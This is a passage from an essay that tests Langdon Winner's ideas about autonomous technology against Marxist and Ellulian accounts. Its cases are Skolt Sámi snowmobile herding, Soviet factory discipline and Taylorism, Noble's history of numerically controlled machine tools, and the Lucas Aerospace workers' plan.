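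A snowmobile owner in Lapland needed petrol, spare parts and a regular supply of money. Herders also started using burlap for temporary fences, and slaughterhouses on trucks came out to the roundups. The burlap and the trucks were useful but hardly necessary, and people can easily mistake a convenience for a requirement once they are used to it.

Winner's imperative is always conditional. If people want electricity for most of their daily activities, he says, they must build as many power stations as it takes. This assumes they will go on using the same amount of electricity, which a government can change with prices or rationing. Winner knows the necessity is conditional, but he worries that people stop noticing the condition and come to regard anyone who questions the next power station as mad or malicious.

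### Who kept the reindeer

A Marxist would start with the money. A sled reindeer fed itself on lichen, but a snowmobile cost $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969, and its owner had to keep buying fuel. To pay for it, a family had to sell more animals or find paid work, so people who had needed fairly little cash now needed it every year to keep herding. Rogers writes that the Skolts also fell into debt and unemployment. The evidence for the new costs is stronger than the evidence for debt. Müller-Wille and Pelto call buying a machine "a severe financial burden", but they don't say how many families borrowed.

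They do say that the first buyers' advantage forced other herders to buy a snowmobile or drop out. The older way of herding depended on tame reindeer, and once some herders chased the animals with machines, they became too wild for a man with a sled to catch. This resembles the position of Marx's mill owners, who had to install better spinning mules or close, except that the herders were not mainly undercutting one another on price. The early buyers could make the old method unworkable for everyone else even without a market.

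The people who were best at herding by snowmobile also acquired reindeer that other owners could no longer reach. A herder proves that he owns a calf by cutting his mark in its ear while it is still following its mother. Ian Whitaker explains in his review of Ingold's *The Skolt Lapps Today* (1976) that this became much harder once owners lost touch with their animals. Many unmarked calves passed to the local herding association, and some people may have taken others illegally. The association auctioned its calves, mostly to the few younger men who had led the change to snowmobiles.

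The Marxist account explains more than drift does about who lost. Winner mentions that some people gained and others lost, but he attributes this largely to how well they adapted. The Marxist account shows that some could afford to adapt and then gained from their neighbours' failure. It also describes the decline in sharing. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, reports that in the old community everyone had enough to get by and people helped weaker members. As herds came under fewer owners, people worked less with other households and relied more on their own families.

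Marx's account does not explain everything. The successful herders did not employ most of the others or live off their labour, so this was not exploitation in Marx's usual sense. Snowmobiles would also have frightened pregnant reindeer under any form of ownership. Herding was mechanised even on Russia's Kola Peninsula, where state organisations owned most of the reindeer.

Shared ownership might still have spared many families. Finnish herders already had associations that ran roundups and had to keep reindeer numbers within a limit. Herders in one Utsjoki district used about 40 snowmobiles in a season, although a roundup needed only eight to ten drivers. An association with a small shared fleet might have done the same work without making every household pay for a machine. Müller-Wille and Pelto don't indicate that anyone proposed this.

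Later changes in Sevettijärvi owed much more to deliberate policy. In 1951 all the Skolts there used reindeer for a living, but by 2002 only a quarter did. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state began to favour larger herds and gave no subsidy to anyone with fewer than 80 reindeer. Itkonen's *Skolt Sami and Industrialization* treats this as state-directed industrialisation. Ellul could reply that officials were only pursuing efficiency, as officials everywhere do. But the state continued with the policy even though 85 per cent of Sevettijärvi's herders objected to it soon after it came in.

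## Soviet industry: Winner on why changing the owners changed little

By the early 1930s the Soviet state owned practically all the country's factories. If machines harmed workers because private capitalists owned them, the harm should have stopped once the state took over. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner asks why the change of ownership made so little difference to how people worked and lived, and he thinks technology was part of the reason.

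### Ends that follow the means

Winner thinks that people often fit their goals to the large technical systems they already have, instead of choosing tools to serve their goals. He calls this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is NASA, which spent the 1960s working towards a moon landing. Once astronauts had walked on the moon, NASA still had its engineers, launch sites and contractors, but no task of the same size. It proposed a space shuttle, flights to Mars and new short-range aircraft. Winner noticed that the basic argument for every project was that the country should not break up such a capable team.

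Winner builds a theory of politics on this. An electricity network or a railway takes years to plan and costs a great deal, so the people who run it try to control anything that might upset the plan, including suppliers, customers and regulators. Politicians usually help them, because a blackout would hurt everyone. Much of a government's work is therefore keeping such systems supplied, and Winner thinks any intelligent person in office would make roughly the same decisions. He calls this technological politics. It can happen without experts in charge, so his theory doesn't need Ellul's new class of technicians. He also doubts Ellul's forecast that the state will eventually direct everything, because an industry powerful enough to get its way with the government can also resist a central planner.

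Most of Winner's American examples would support a Marxist argument just as well. He mentions power companies that spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis, and Lockheed, the aircraft company, which bribed officials in Japan and the Netherlands to buy its planes. In both cases, the companies were trying to increase their sales.

Winner himself states the Marxist objection that what he calls technological imperatives are really "footprints of ruling class power", and that the powerful arrange things so deftly that their interests look like necessities. He replies that people of any class, once in control, "will be forced to take approximately the same steps" to maintain and expand the technology. Evidence from the United States can't settle this, because capitalists controlled industry there all along, so Winner turns to the Soviet Union.

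Winner divides the aims of twentieth-century socialists into two groups. The first group contains the ordinary goals of any industrial country, such as jobs, growth, more goods and a strong army. He calls a state that pursues these a "technological maintenance state". The second group contains the communist goals of abolishing classes, letting workers take part in running the economy and the state, and eventually ending exploitation and the division of labour. In 1977 he called the Soviet record on the ordinary goals "a remarkable success" but said the country had "failed miserably" on the communist ones.

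### Engels's cotton mill and Lenin's railways

Engels had already told socialists not to expect too much freedom at work. In *On Authority*, an 1872 essay against the anarchists, he imagines that a revolution has removed the capitalists and that workers own a cotton mill together. The cotton still has to pass through at least six operations. Everyone must start and stop when the steam engine does, and somebody has to settle the questions that come up all day. Engels makes the same argument about a railway, where people must keep to exact times or trains will crash, and about a ship in a storm. He concludes that using the forces of nature subjects people to "a veritable despotism independent of all social organisation", and that abolishing authority in large-scale industry would mean abolishing the industry itself.

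Marx had been more careful and blamed the despotism of the mill on the capitalist use of machinery. Engels expected it in every society, which makes him sound more like Ellul than like Marx on this subject. The anarchist critic judgesabo points out in *Read On Authority* that Engels's view fits oddly with the rest of his and Marx's theory, since socialism was supposed to stop the worker from being an appendage of the machine.

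But Engels shows only that a mill needs common rules, not that it needs a boss. He uses "authority" for both. In his mill, the workers first agree on the hours, and a majority vote may settle the other questions. A spinner who has to keep hours she voted on is less free than someone working alone at home, but she has more say than a spinner whose employer sets the hours and can dismiss her.

Lenin quoted Engels's essay with approval in *State and Revolution*, which he wrote in late summer 1917, shortly before he took power. He promised that workers would replace the old officials with people they could elect and recall, who would earn ordinary wages and take turns at the job. He thought this was practical because capitalism had reduced accounting and supervision to watching, recording and issuing receipts, which required only literacy and simple arithmetic. He made an exception for engineers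 and agronomists, who he said were obeying the capitalists and would work even better under the armed workers.

Winner thinks this exception undermines the plan. People with rare knowledge might ask for higher pay and form a class of their own, and if workers chose a less productive way of working, somebody would have to decide whether to let them. The question of pay came up almost immediately. According to the editors' notes to Lenin's pamphlet *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government*, a decree of late 1917 limited ministers' salaries to 500 roubles a month plus family allowances, roughly a worker's average wage. In January 1918 Lenin explained that the decree did not limit what the government could pay experts.

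In the pamphlet, published that April, Lenin called on Russians to "learn to work" and proposed trying piece-work and the methods of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer. Taylor's followers timed each movement of a job and dropped the unnecessary ones. Managers then told workers which movements to make and paid them by output. Before the war Lenin had called this the enslavement of man by the machine. Now he described it as a combination of refined brutality and great scientific achievement, and he wanted Russia to adopt the scientific part.

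Lenin also defended a decree that gave individual railway executives what he called dictatorial powers. He argued that large-scale industry needs thousands of people to subordinate their will to the will of one person. That person would be like the conductor of an orchestra if the workers were disciplined enough, but would have to be a dictator if they weren't. To balance this, Lenin wanted many forms of "control from below", and he hoped that every worker would help govern by doing unpaid state duties after an eight-hour day.

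Lenin's demand for one-man rule went further than Engels, who had said that either a single delegate or a committee carrying out the majority's decisions could run a railway. Both men were describing the same kind of machinery, so it can't have forced Lenin to choose one-man rule. He chose it because the railways were breaking down, food was not reaching the cities, and he did not trust the discipline of the people running the railways.

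### Winner's "firm no"

Lenin expected the conflict between discipline and freedom to disappear in the end. In 1920 he told young Communists that they could build a communist society only after electrifying the whole country. Following Marx, he thought an enormous growth in production would eventually let people end the division between mental and physical labour. He thought the capitalists were holding this growth back.

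Winner thinks Lenin was wrong about the direction of change. Some jobs do become simpler, but larger and more complicated systems need more specialists, and the gap between mental and physical work widens. Winner is convinced that people cannot have both the productivity of modern technology and a communal life without division of labour, social hierarchy or political domination.

Winner is more convincing about the division of labour than about the rest. Nobody can be a good metallurgist, train driver and accountant at once, and a country needs all three to make steel. But it doesn't follow that the metallurgist must give the driver orders or earn five times as much. Specialists may dominate other people because they are hard to replace, or because somebody above them has given them the power. We can't tell which from Winner's evidence that jobs multiply. Marx did not always expect people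 to be free at work. In the third volume of *Capital*, he says that freedom begins where necessary labour ends, and that a shorter working day is its basic condition. People could still gain that kind of freedom even if Winner is right about industrial work.

Winner's conclusion was also less radical than it sounds. In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), the economists Clark Kerr, John Dunlop and two colleagues had argued that industry was making countries more alike whatever their politics, and that all of them had managers and people who were managed. Foster (1994), in *Introduction to Special Issue Commemorating the Twentieth Anniversary*, calls this the leading interpretation of work at the time and recalls how confidently people held it. When Winner heard Mario Savio speak at Berkeley, Savio was attacking Kerr, then president of the University of California. Kerr's group was fairly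 content with the outcome they described and Winner was not, but they agreed that a revolution would not prevent it.

Winner calls the requirements of the inherited systems "one of the more important" causes of Soviet policy. He says that people whose survival is at stake will not want to tamper with the machinery. But he also lists the personalities of Soviet leaders, their factional conflicts, war and economic crisis as causes, and says it would be absurd to explain Soviet policy by technology alone.

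### What the workers lost and kept

For a few months in 1917 and 1918, elected committees had a real say in running many Russian factories, and a decree gave them the right to see the accounts. The economy then collapsed. By 1920 industrial output was about a fifth of its prewar level, and many workers had left for the villages or the army. The government replaced boards, on which workers often sat, with single managers. According to the historian E. H. Carr, by the end of 1920 one-man management was in place at 1,783 of the 2,051 important enterprises whose management arrangements were known.

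In the spring of 1918 a group of Bolsheviks called the Left Communists opposed both Taylorism and individual managers. One of them, Nikolai Osinsky, warned that if the workers did not build socialism themselves, somebody would build state capitalism instead. The party leadership outvoted these critics and later banned organised factions. We can't tell whether the critics' plan would have kept the trains running, but the leaders chose the new managers after hearing the arguments against them.

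The best-known Soviet Taylorist was Aleksei Gastev, a metalworker and poet who had been an official of the metalworkers' union. The union was one of the bodies Lenin praised for drawing up rules on labour discipline. Gastev looked forward to workers so alike in their habits that one could refer to them by letters or numbers. At the Central Institute of Labour, which he founded in Moscow in 1920, beginners learned to hammer by holding a hammer that a machine moved, until their arms picked up the rhythm.

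Gastev's opponents, led by the Communist journalist Platon Kerzhentsev, complained that he studied the worker's muscles and ignored his mind. They wanted ordinary workers to help improve how factories and offices ran. In *Soviet Taylorism Revisited*, Sochor (1981) asks why people who claimed to speak for the "communist point of view" wanted only to modify Taylor's method rather than reject it. Winner would answer that they needed the output. Another possible answer is that Lenin had already approved the method, and few Communists wanted to argue with him. Gastev kept his institute until 1938, when the secret police arrested him, and they shot him the following year.

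Workers lost more after 1928, when Stalin began the first Five-Year Plan. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist who founded the group that became Harman's party, says that in the first years after the revolution only the trade unions could fix wage rates. In the 1920s they negotiated rates with management, and under the plan they lost this role as well. Cliff quotes a Soviet statement that party and union organisations "may not interfere" with a manager's orders. Living standards also fell, reaching their worst point in 1933, and the economic historian Alec Nove thought this was the steepest peacetime fall on record.

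In 1929 the government also introduced a working week that fits Winner's idea of reverse adaptation better than any of his own Soviet examples. To keep the machines running every day, it abolished the common day of rest. Each worker had four days on and one off, but the days off were staggered so that a fifth of the staff was off on any given day, and a husband and wife might never have the same day off. The government had changed family life to suit the equipment. It largely gave up the experiment within about two years, and a common rest day came back. It did so because the shared machines, which nobody looked after, kept breaking down, not because families had asked for the change.

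The historian Donald Filtzer, who studied the factories of the 1930s, found that Soviet workers could no longer strike or organise but could still leave, because every manager was short of labour. In 1930 the average industrial worker changed jobs about every eight months, and the average coal miner every four. Managers overlooked lateness and set easy targets to keep people. In June 1940 the state made it a crime to leave a job without permission, and a worker who came in more than 20 minutes late could lose a quarter of his pay for up to six months. After the government repealed the law in 1956, most workers had secure jobs and a fairly slow pace, but the goods they could buy were poor.

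Workers could also suggest small improvements to equipment. Lee (1977) compares these "rationalization" proposals to the suggestion boxes in western firms, but says the Soviet scheme required enterprises to assign staff to assess the ideas and set aside money to carry them out. The scheme gave workers some influence over how the machines worked, but none over what the factory was for.

Historians still dispute how much all this resembled capitalism, and Haynes says their disagreement over the Soviet workplace is fundamental. Nealy (2022), in *Making Socialism Work*, finds many features of flexible capitalist production in Soviet plants by the mid-1960s. From 1967, for instance, a chemical works at Shchekino could cut its staff and share part of the saved wages among those who stayed. That supports Winner, but managers at most Soviet plants hoarded workers, whereas American managers laid them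 off when orders fell. A worker's chance of losing his job depended much more on the economic system than on the machines, which were similar in both countries.

Winner's praise for Soviet growth also looks less justified now. Growth was already slowing when he wrote, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Cliff cites an estimate that labour productivity in East Germany, the highest in eastern Europe, was only 29 per cent of the western level. If similar technology led every ruling group to about the same results, the gap should have been much smaller.

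### Marxist replies

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) contains an answer to Winner, though it appeared three years before Winner's book. Braverman was an American Marxist who had been a metalworker and, as *Against Management* notes, a member of the Socialist Workers Party. His book, best known for its account of how managers took the skill out of jobs, says that the Bolsheviks never seriously tried to organise work in a new way. Their failure to create a new kind of factory therefore can't show that one is impossible. Braverman adds that capitalists also began with inherited methods and took a long time to develop their own.

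Braverman blames Marxists for this. As Coombs summarises his account in *Labour and Monopoly Capital*, a review of Braverman's book, socialists before the First World War were so impressed by the productivity of modern industry that they came to accept the factory as inevitable, though open to improvement. The Soviet party then copied the most advanced capitalist methods to catch up. Coombs agrees that they were uncritical but thinks Braverman treats their attitude as a mistake when it was part of a whole Marxist orthodoxy. Bon and Bon-Rudin (1976) still defended the orthodox view in *Toward a Critique of Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital*, complaining that Braverman saw machinery as a single worker sees it and so denied that capitalist industry was revolutionary.

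Braverman's point that the experiment was never tried is the best reply to Winner, because it is about what the Soviet evidence can prove. But Winner can still ask why nobody in power tried it. If every revolutionary government puts the experiment off because it is poor and under attack, he doesn't need to show that the experiment would have failed.

The French sociologist Robert Linhart, a Maoist who had worked on a Citroën assembly line, looked more closely at Lenin's reasons in *Lénine, les paysans, Taylor* (1976). He thought Lenin had found his model of socialist work on the railways, in a winter when hungry cities depended on the trains, and had then applied it to industry in general. Lenin also hoped that Taylor's methods would shorten the working day and leave people time to govern. Linhart saw a contradiction in this, because a man who spends his day carrying out movements that somebody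 else has worked out gets little practice in making decisions.

Trotskyists usually stress the circumstances. *Lenin in a year*, a commentary on the 1918 pamphlet, describes a country that faced famine and illiteracy and had just given up 40 per cent of its industrial capacity in the peace treaty with Germany. Trotsky later compared the origin of Soviet bureaucracy to a queue outside a shop. When goods are short, the queue grows, someone has to appoint a policeman to keep order, and the policeman makes sure he gets his share.

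The comparison explains privilege better than it explains the organisation of work. War and hunger made discipline harsher, but the Bolshevik leaders already believed in it. Lenin was quoting Engels on authority in 1917, and he called for obedience to a single will in April 1918, before the civil war had spread across the country. In 1920 Trotsky wrote that without the civil war the government would have introduced one-man management sooner and less painfully.

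Another group of Marxists denied that the owners had really changed. Cliff, in *State Capitalism in Russia*, calls the Stalinist bureaucracy a class and the "extreme and pure" personification of capital. Harman's "USSR Ltd" is based on this theory, in which officials take the place of Marx's mill owners. Cliff later argued that workers would have defended a state that was theirs, and in 1989 the workers of eastern Europe did not defend the regimes there. The Australian anarchist Crossin, in *The Soviet Union*, likewise says that Soviet industrialisation produced workers who had no property and no control over production, "the same as in the West".

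On this view, the Soviet Union can't count as evidence against Marxism, because its workers never controlled the factories. That is a fair reply to anyone who equates state ownership with workers' power. But it also makes the Marxist claim harder to test, because if every country where workers still take orders counts as capitalist, no country could be evidence that this continues after capitalism ends.

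### War or the machines?

In February 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under. Economists disagree about how far fear of war explains the plan, and many western accounts treat the priority for heavy industry mainly as a strategy for growth. If Stalin meant what he said, the pressure came from armed rivals, as it did with the atomic bomb, rather than from any particular technology.

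No technology required the speed. *Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* quotes the economist Vladimir Bazarov, who warned the state planning agency in February 1929 that so many projects, without trained people to run them, meant "a chaos guaranteed in advance". The leadership ignored his advice, though it was technically sound. The large increases in output also don't show that the methods were the only ones possible. Soviet economists claimed that industrial production had risen by 650 per cent between 1928 and 1938. Dunayevskaya (1942) answered in *An Analysis of Russian Economy* that a country which starts late can use what others have invented.

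The Soviet Union borrowed extensively from American industry between the wars, though historians still argue about how much American technology and expertise contributed (Bailes 2009, *The American Connection*). Albert Kahn's firm in Detroit, which had designed factories for Ford, also designed the tractor works at Stalingrad, so in this case the likeness that had struck Ellul came from using the same architects.

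We can't tell from the Soviet Union alone how much of the discipline came from the machines and how much from military competition, because it always had both. We would need a socialist country with modern industry and no enemies to separate their effects, and there has never been one.

China is a partial substitute. Winner mentions its "three-in-one" teams, in which workers, technicians and managers solved problems together, but says the evidence for their success was inconclusive. In 1960 Mao Zedong endorsed rules from the Anshan steelworks as an alternative to the Soviet ones. Under them, managers did some manual labour and workers took part in management. The French Marxist Charles Bettelheim visited Chinese factories in 1971 and was enthusiastic, although he saw only what his hosts showed him. The American sociologist Andrew Walder later interviewed people who had left China for Hong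 Kong. The factories they described sounded much less democratic, because workers depended on their supervisors and the party for housing, benefits and a good political record.

Chinese troops fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969, while the campaign against managers' privileges was still going on. So fear of a powerful enemy does not always lead a government to strengthen its managers, at least in official policy. After Mao died in 1976, his successors brought back bonuses and restored the managers' authority, though the state still owned the factories and most of the machines were the same.

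## Automatic machine tools: evidence that managers chose the design

Soviet factories imported or copied many of their machines, so their history is weak evidence about whether people with different aims would have designed different ones. The American historian David Noble studied a better test case. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways of automating the same metalworking job. One relied on a skilled worker, and managers could run the other from an office. In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), Noble argued that American industry chose the office method partly because managers wanted more control over their workers. He gave a longer account in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011). This case is probably the best historical evidence for the class-power view, because there was a working alternative and Noble could interview people who had helped to develop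 both methods.

### Two ways to make a tape

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts away metal until a part has the right shape. In the 1940s a machinist controlled it with cranks and levers, and judged by eye, ear and touch how the cut was going. Most shops made parts in small batches, so they needed an automatic machine that could make a different part when somebody changed a tape. Engineers already knew how to make motors follow signals, because they had built automatic gun controls during the war. Getting the instructions onto the tape was harder.

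With record-playback, a machinist made the first part in the usual way while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape, so anyone who could machine the part could make the tape. Playing the tape made the machine repeat the movements and cut another part. General Electric engineers in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated such a system in 1947, and it was accurate to a thousandth of an inch.

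In numerical control, a programmer starts from the engineer's drawing, describes the part mathematically, works out the path of the cutter, and divides the path into hundreds or thousands of small instructions. If the part has a rounded corner that is a quarter of a circle with a one-inch radius, the programmer can replace the curve with 18 short straight cuts, each covering five degrees, and keep the edge within about a thousandth of an inch of the true curve. But someone has to calculate where each cut ends and allow for the width of the cutter.

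John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea of numerical control to the US Air Force in 1949. He gave most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where engineers demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. The calculations took so long by hand that MIT later developed a computer language for them called APT. APT required a large computer and a programmer with mathematical training, which few small shops could afford.

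### What the Air Force paid for

The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, often in metals that were hard to cut. Some parts required a machine that could control five movements at once, typically sliding in three directions and tilting in two. Noble concedes that neither manual methods nor record-playback could do this work.

Even so, private industry was slow to take up numerical control. By 1953 only one American machine-tool builder had invested its own money in it. In 1955 Air Force officials changed a large order for machine tools to specify numerical control, although only three such systems existed. The Air Force bought 105 machines, installed them in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Noble puts the total public cost at more than $62 million. The builders were competing to meet Air Force specifications, so they had little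 reason to design a cheap machine for anyone else. The Air Force also promoted APT as the industry standard, which Noble thinks held back simpler languages for a decade.

Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to develop automatic controls for machine tools. The expected customers did not appear, and the firms abandoned all four. British employers presumably wanted control over their machinists as much as American employers did. If so, that wish was not enough to create a market, and the Air Force's money probably mattered more in the United States than Noble's emphasis on managers suggests.

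### "Why shouldn't we have it?"

The Air Force's needs explain why aircraft makers used numerical control, but not why nobody developed record-playback for simpler parts. Noble says record-playback could have done more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs, and he looks for the reason it wasn't developed at General Electric.

The company had lost a bitter strike at Schenectady in 1946. Soon afterwards, a young engineer there named Lowell Holmes read a magazine article called "Machines Without Men" and began work on record-playback. He and his colleagues also hoped to reduce the need for skilled labour, since one good machinist could make tapes for many machines. But a machinist still had to make the tapes, and the visitors who came to see the system were unenthusiastic.

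One engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback let the machinist control the speed, the number of cuts and the output. Numerical control gave that control to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have it?" Another said managers liked being able to write down what they wanted without having to argue. A third recalled that Bethlehem Steel had asked for an automatic machine to grind steel rolls because its operators were deciding how many to finish in a day.

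The Bethlehem story is the most useful, because it concerns a customer who asked for control. The other two men were describing, in the 1970s, what they thought managers had wanted when making decisions around 1950. Noble also relies heavily on a remark by an engineer from a machine-tool company, who wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". Noble thinks that "what I do" partly meant what the workers did. But the remark says "I" both times, and Noble accepts that the engineer was also making a simpler point, that a recording can't be better than the person who makes it.

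There were also ordinary reasons to turn record-playback down. The system had about two hundred electronic tubes, and it introduced errors both when recording a movement and when playing it back. The engineers could not yet play a tape faster than they had recorded it, and Holmes ran out of money before he could fix such problems. General Electric showed the system to machine builders but made little effort to reach the small shops that might have wanted it. Holmes's boss thought many users never knew it existed.

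Noble replies that numerical control had plenty of faults too, and the Air Force paid to fix them. This is a good argument, because nobody knows how well record-playback would have worked after ten years of similar support. But Noble also mentions that makers of industrial robots went on using record-playback for decades, so managers did not reject every machine that copied a worker. A robot spraying paint does not have to be accurate to a thousandth of an inch, which suggests that engineering contributed to the different outcomes.

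### Did the machines take away the skill?

Braverman had already used numerical control as a main example of his deskilling thesis, which holds that employers separate the planning of work from doing it. A few people in an office do the planning, and employers can pay the other workers less because those workers need less training. He saw no technical reason why a machinist should not both write the program and run the machine. He thought managers divided the job because the labor for the separate pieces cost less.

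Noble agrees about what managers wanted but thinks Braverman assumed too quickly that they got it. General Electric's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, put the operators of its new tape-controlled lathes on a lower pay grade than men who ran ordinary ones, because it expected the tape to do the skilled work. But the castings were uneven, the tools wore down and the tapes contained mistakes, so the operators had to keep making adjustments. In January 1965 their union shut the plant for four weeks, and the company gave them the higher grade.

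The operators also kept some control of the pace. They needed the machine's speed dial to slow the cut when a casting was rough, and in many shops Noble found every dial set at 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by writing programs that ran at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, but then the machines turned out bad parts. Like the owners of self-acting mules, these managers still needed skilled workers to cooperate.

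By 1968 the new lathes were causing delays throughout the Lynn plant. The company tried removing the foremen from one group of machines. It paid 21 operators and three leaders a 10 per cent bonus, and let them help correct tapes, plan jobs and diagnose faults. Six months later, some managers said output was up, while others said the machines were no busier than before. The company later brought the foremen back, and ended the programme in 1975.

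Noble's evidence does not fully support his conclusion that General Electric knowingly gave up profitable production to keep control of its workers. The company never gave the union figures from before the programme, so we can't tell how much output had changed. It also had a financial reason to end the programme, because the union wanted to extend it, and the bonus with it, to the rest of the plant. A union official who had supported the programme thought the real reason was that the company was losing control of the workforce, though both explanations could be true.

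A state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, in Norway, used the same types of computer-controlled machine as Lynn. Managers at Lynn did not let operators change the programs and often locked the controls, but Noble found that operators at Kongsberg had learned programming and routinely rewrote parts of the tapes. A programmer there told him that "the operator knows best". Noble says this was unusual even in Norway, and he credits it mainly to a strong union that had spent years studying the new technology. So the workers' bargaining power seems to have mattered more than who owned the factory. Kongsberg also weakens Noble's claim that managers' control was part of the design, because workers with enough power could use much the same machines differently.

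The Society for the History of Technology says that Noble's book had "a distinctly polarized reception", and the question of skill was one reason. Kuttner and Fallows discussed it in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, wrote that aerospace had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines and that machinists in small shops were learning to program, which was "the opposite of deskilling". Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes away skill. Kuttner's business gave him a reason to be optimistic, but other evidence supports him. In the later 1980s Maryellen Kelley surveyed managers at about a thousand American plants and found that operators were more likely to write programs in small plants than in large ones. A few years earlier, Arndt Sorge and his colleagues had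 compared British and West German factories and found that the German firms more often let machinists do the programming, while the British ones tended to give it to a separate office.

These studies count against Braverman's thesis as a general law, though not against his view that some managers wanted to divide the work. Private owners controlled most of the factories in all three countries, yet they organised the work differently. Training and bargaining power probably explain part of the difference, and a small shop may have nobody else to write the program.

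### Marcuse and Feenberg on what goes into a design

Marcuse had made a broader claim than Noble's in a mid-1960s essay on the sociologist Max Weber. He argued that the interests of those who dominate society "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus". He thought that technical reason, the habit of treating people and things as objects to calculate and control, already served those interests before anyone decided how to use a particular machine. Winner's comparison of Marcuse with Ellul is fair but limited, because Ellul did not think that technical reason served ruling interests.

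The MIT engineers fit Marcuse's account quite well. Few had any machining experience, and Noble says that engineers like them regarded a machinist's judgment as a source of "human error". Their idea of a good machine happened to be one that employers would like, so they need not have been trying to help employers. But an engineer can also dislike variation because it ruins parts. Noble says that engineers' distrust of human judgment reflects capital's distrust of labour, but he asserts this more than he proves it.

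The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a larger difficulty in 1968. He thought Marcuse could not say what a different technology would be like, because any society that has to work to survive will want to predict and control nature, and even a socialist one would need lathes that cut to the right size.

Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who had studied under Marcuse, tried to make the idea more specific in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991). He uses the term "technical code" for a standard way of solving a technical problem that also builds in somebody's interests. His best-known example is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century, while boat owners resisted paying for safer ones. In 1852 Congress imposed effective safety rules, which required thicker walls and safety valves. Engineers came to regard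 these as part of a proper boiler, and after a while nobody calculated how much money a more dangerous one would save.

Feenberg uses this argument against two opposite views of technology. People who see technology as a neutral tool ask only who uses it and for what, so they would have a workers' government take over the Lynn lathes as they were. Ellul thinks that the methods bring their own requirements, so he would expect the office to stay in charge under any government. Feenberg objects that both views take the design as given and leave people to accept it or do without it. He would want the workers to have a say in designing the lathe, so that they could program it themselves.

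This fits the history of machine tools better than either of the views he rejects. But it supports the class-power view less than it may seem to, because Congress changed the code for boilers without changing who owned the boats. It can also be hard to identify a technical code without already knowing who gained from the design. Numerical control suited the Air Force, computer enthusiasts and many factory managers, and we can't tell from the machines whose interest was decisive.

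### Could Ellul say the better method won?

Ellul's obvious reply to Noble is that numerical control was more efficient. He would be right about the most complicated aircraft parts, which record-playback could not make. With numerical control, an engineer can also change a part slightly by altering a few numbers in a program, whereas with record-playback a machinist has to cut the part again to make a new recording. This advantage grew as computers became cheaper, and numerical control would probably have overtaken record-playback even if both had started with the same support.

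But Ellul claims that people adopt the better method once they can measure the results, and in the 1950s hardly anybody measured them. Noble says that firms rarely checked whether a new machine had earned back its cost, and that many early buyers went bankrupt because they believed the salesmen. Managers and engineers were convinced that replacing workers with machines was always a good idea. Ellul might say that this faith is what he means by a technical society. The faith would explain why people kept automating, but then they would have been following a belief about efficiency that could be wrong.

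Ellul's reply also does not explain who got to write the programs. In 1981 the Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak introduced a control that let an operator enter a part's shape at the machine, while a built-in computer worked out the cutter's path. It combined numerical control with shop-floor programming, which many managers at General Electric had treated as incompatible. Record-playback may well have lost because it was less efficient, but efficiency did not require managers to keep the programming in an office.

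### The Lucas plan

Noble's machinists mostly fought over how to use machines that others had chosen. Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, also tried to choose what their company made. About half its output was for the military (MayDay Rooms, *Lucas Plan*). In 1974 the company announced job cuts. Shop stewards formed a joint committee across 17 factories and 13 trade unions (Rai 2016, *The Lucas Aerospace Plan*). Tony Benn, the industry minister, suggested that they write their own business plan.

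The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee (1976) produced a plan with more than 150 product ideas, including wind turbines and hybrid power packs. The stewards also looked for ways to organise production without subordinating the worker to the machine. They proposed remote-controlled devices that would work in dangerous places by copying an operator's movements, so that the skill would stay with the operator, as with record-playback.

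The company dismissed the plan. MayDay Rooms says that neither the Labour government nor the unions could put enough pressure on management to reverse the decision. Lucas never tried most of the products, so we do not know whether it could have made them at a profit in the 1970s. Other private firms later built large businesses on wind turbines and hybrid engines, so the products themselves were acceptable to capitalist owners. Lucas's managers may have objected less to the products than to letting shop stewards decide what the company made.

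## The tomato harvester and the low bridges: Winner on politics built into things

Noble's best witnesses remembered managers who wanted a machine because it gave them control over their workers. Winner thought that a new machine could also shift power when nobody intended it to, and his main example was a tomato harvester. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) makes two claims. The first is that people can settle a dispute in somebody's favour by how they design or arrange a thing. The second is that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular kind of authority. The difference matters because people can correct a biased design, but if a technology needs armed guards and secrecy, they can avoid these only by doing without the technology.

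### A machine, and a tomato to fit it

Until the 1960s, crews picked California's canning tomatoes by hand, going through each field three or four times as the fruit ripened. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California worked on a machine to harvest a field in one pass. It cut the whole plant, shook off the fruit and carried it past workers who threw out the green tomatoes. But tomatoes on one plant usually ripened at different times, and they burst when a machine shook them, so the university's plant breeders developed a tougher tomato that ripened all at once. Winner says it was also less tasty. Changing the tomato to suit the machine is close to what he had earlier called reverse adaptation.

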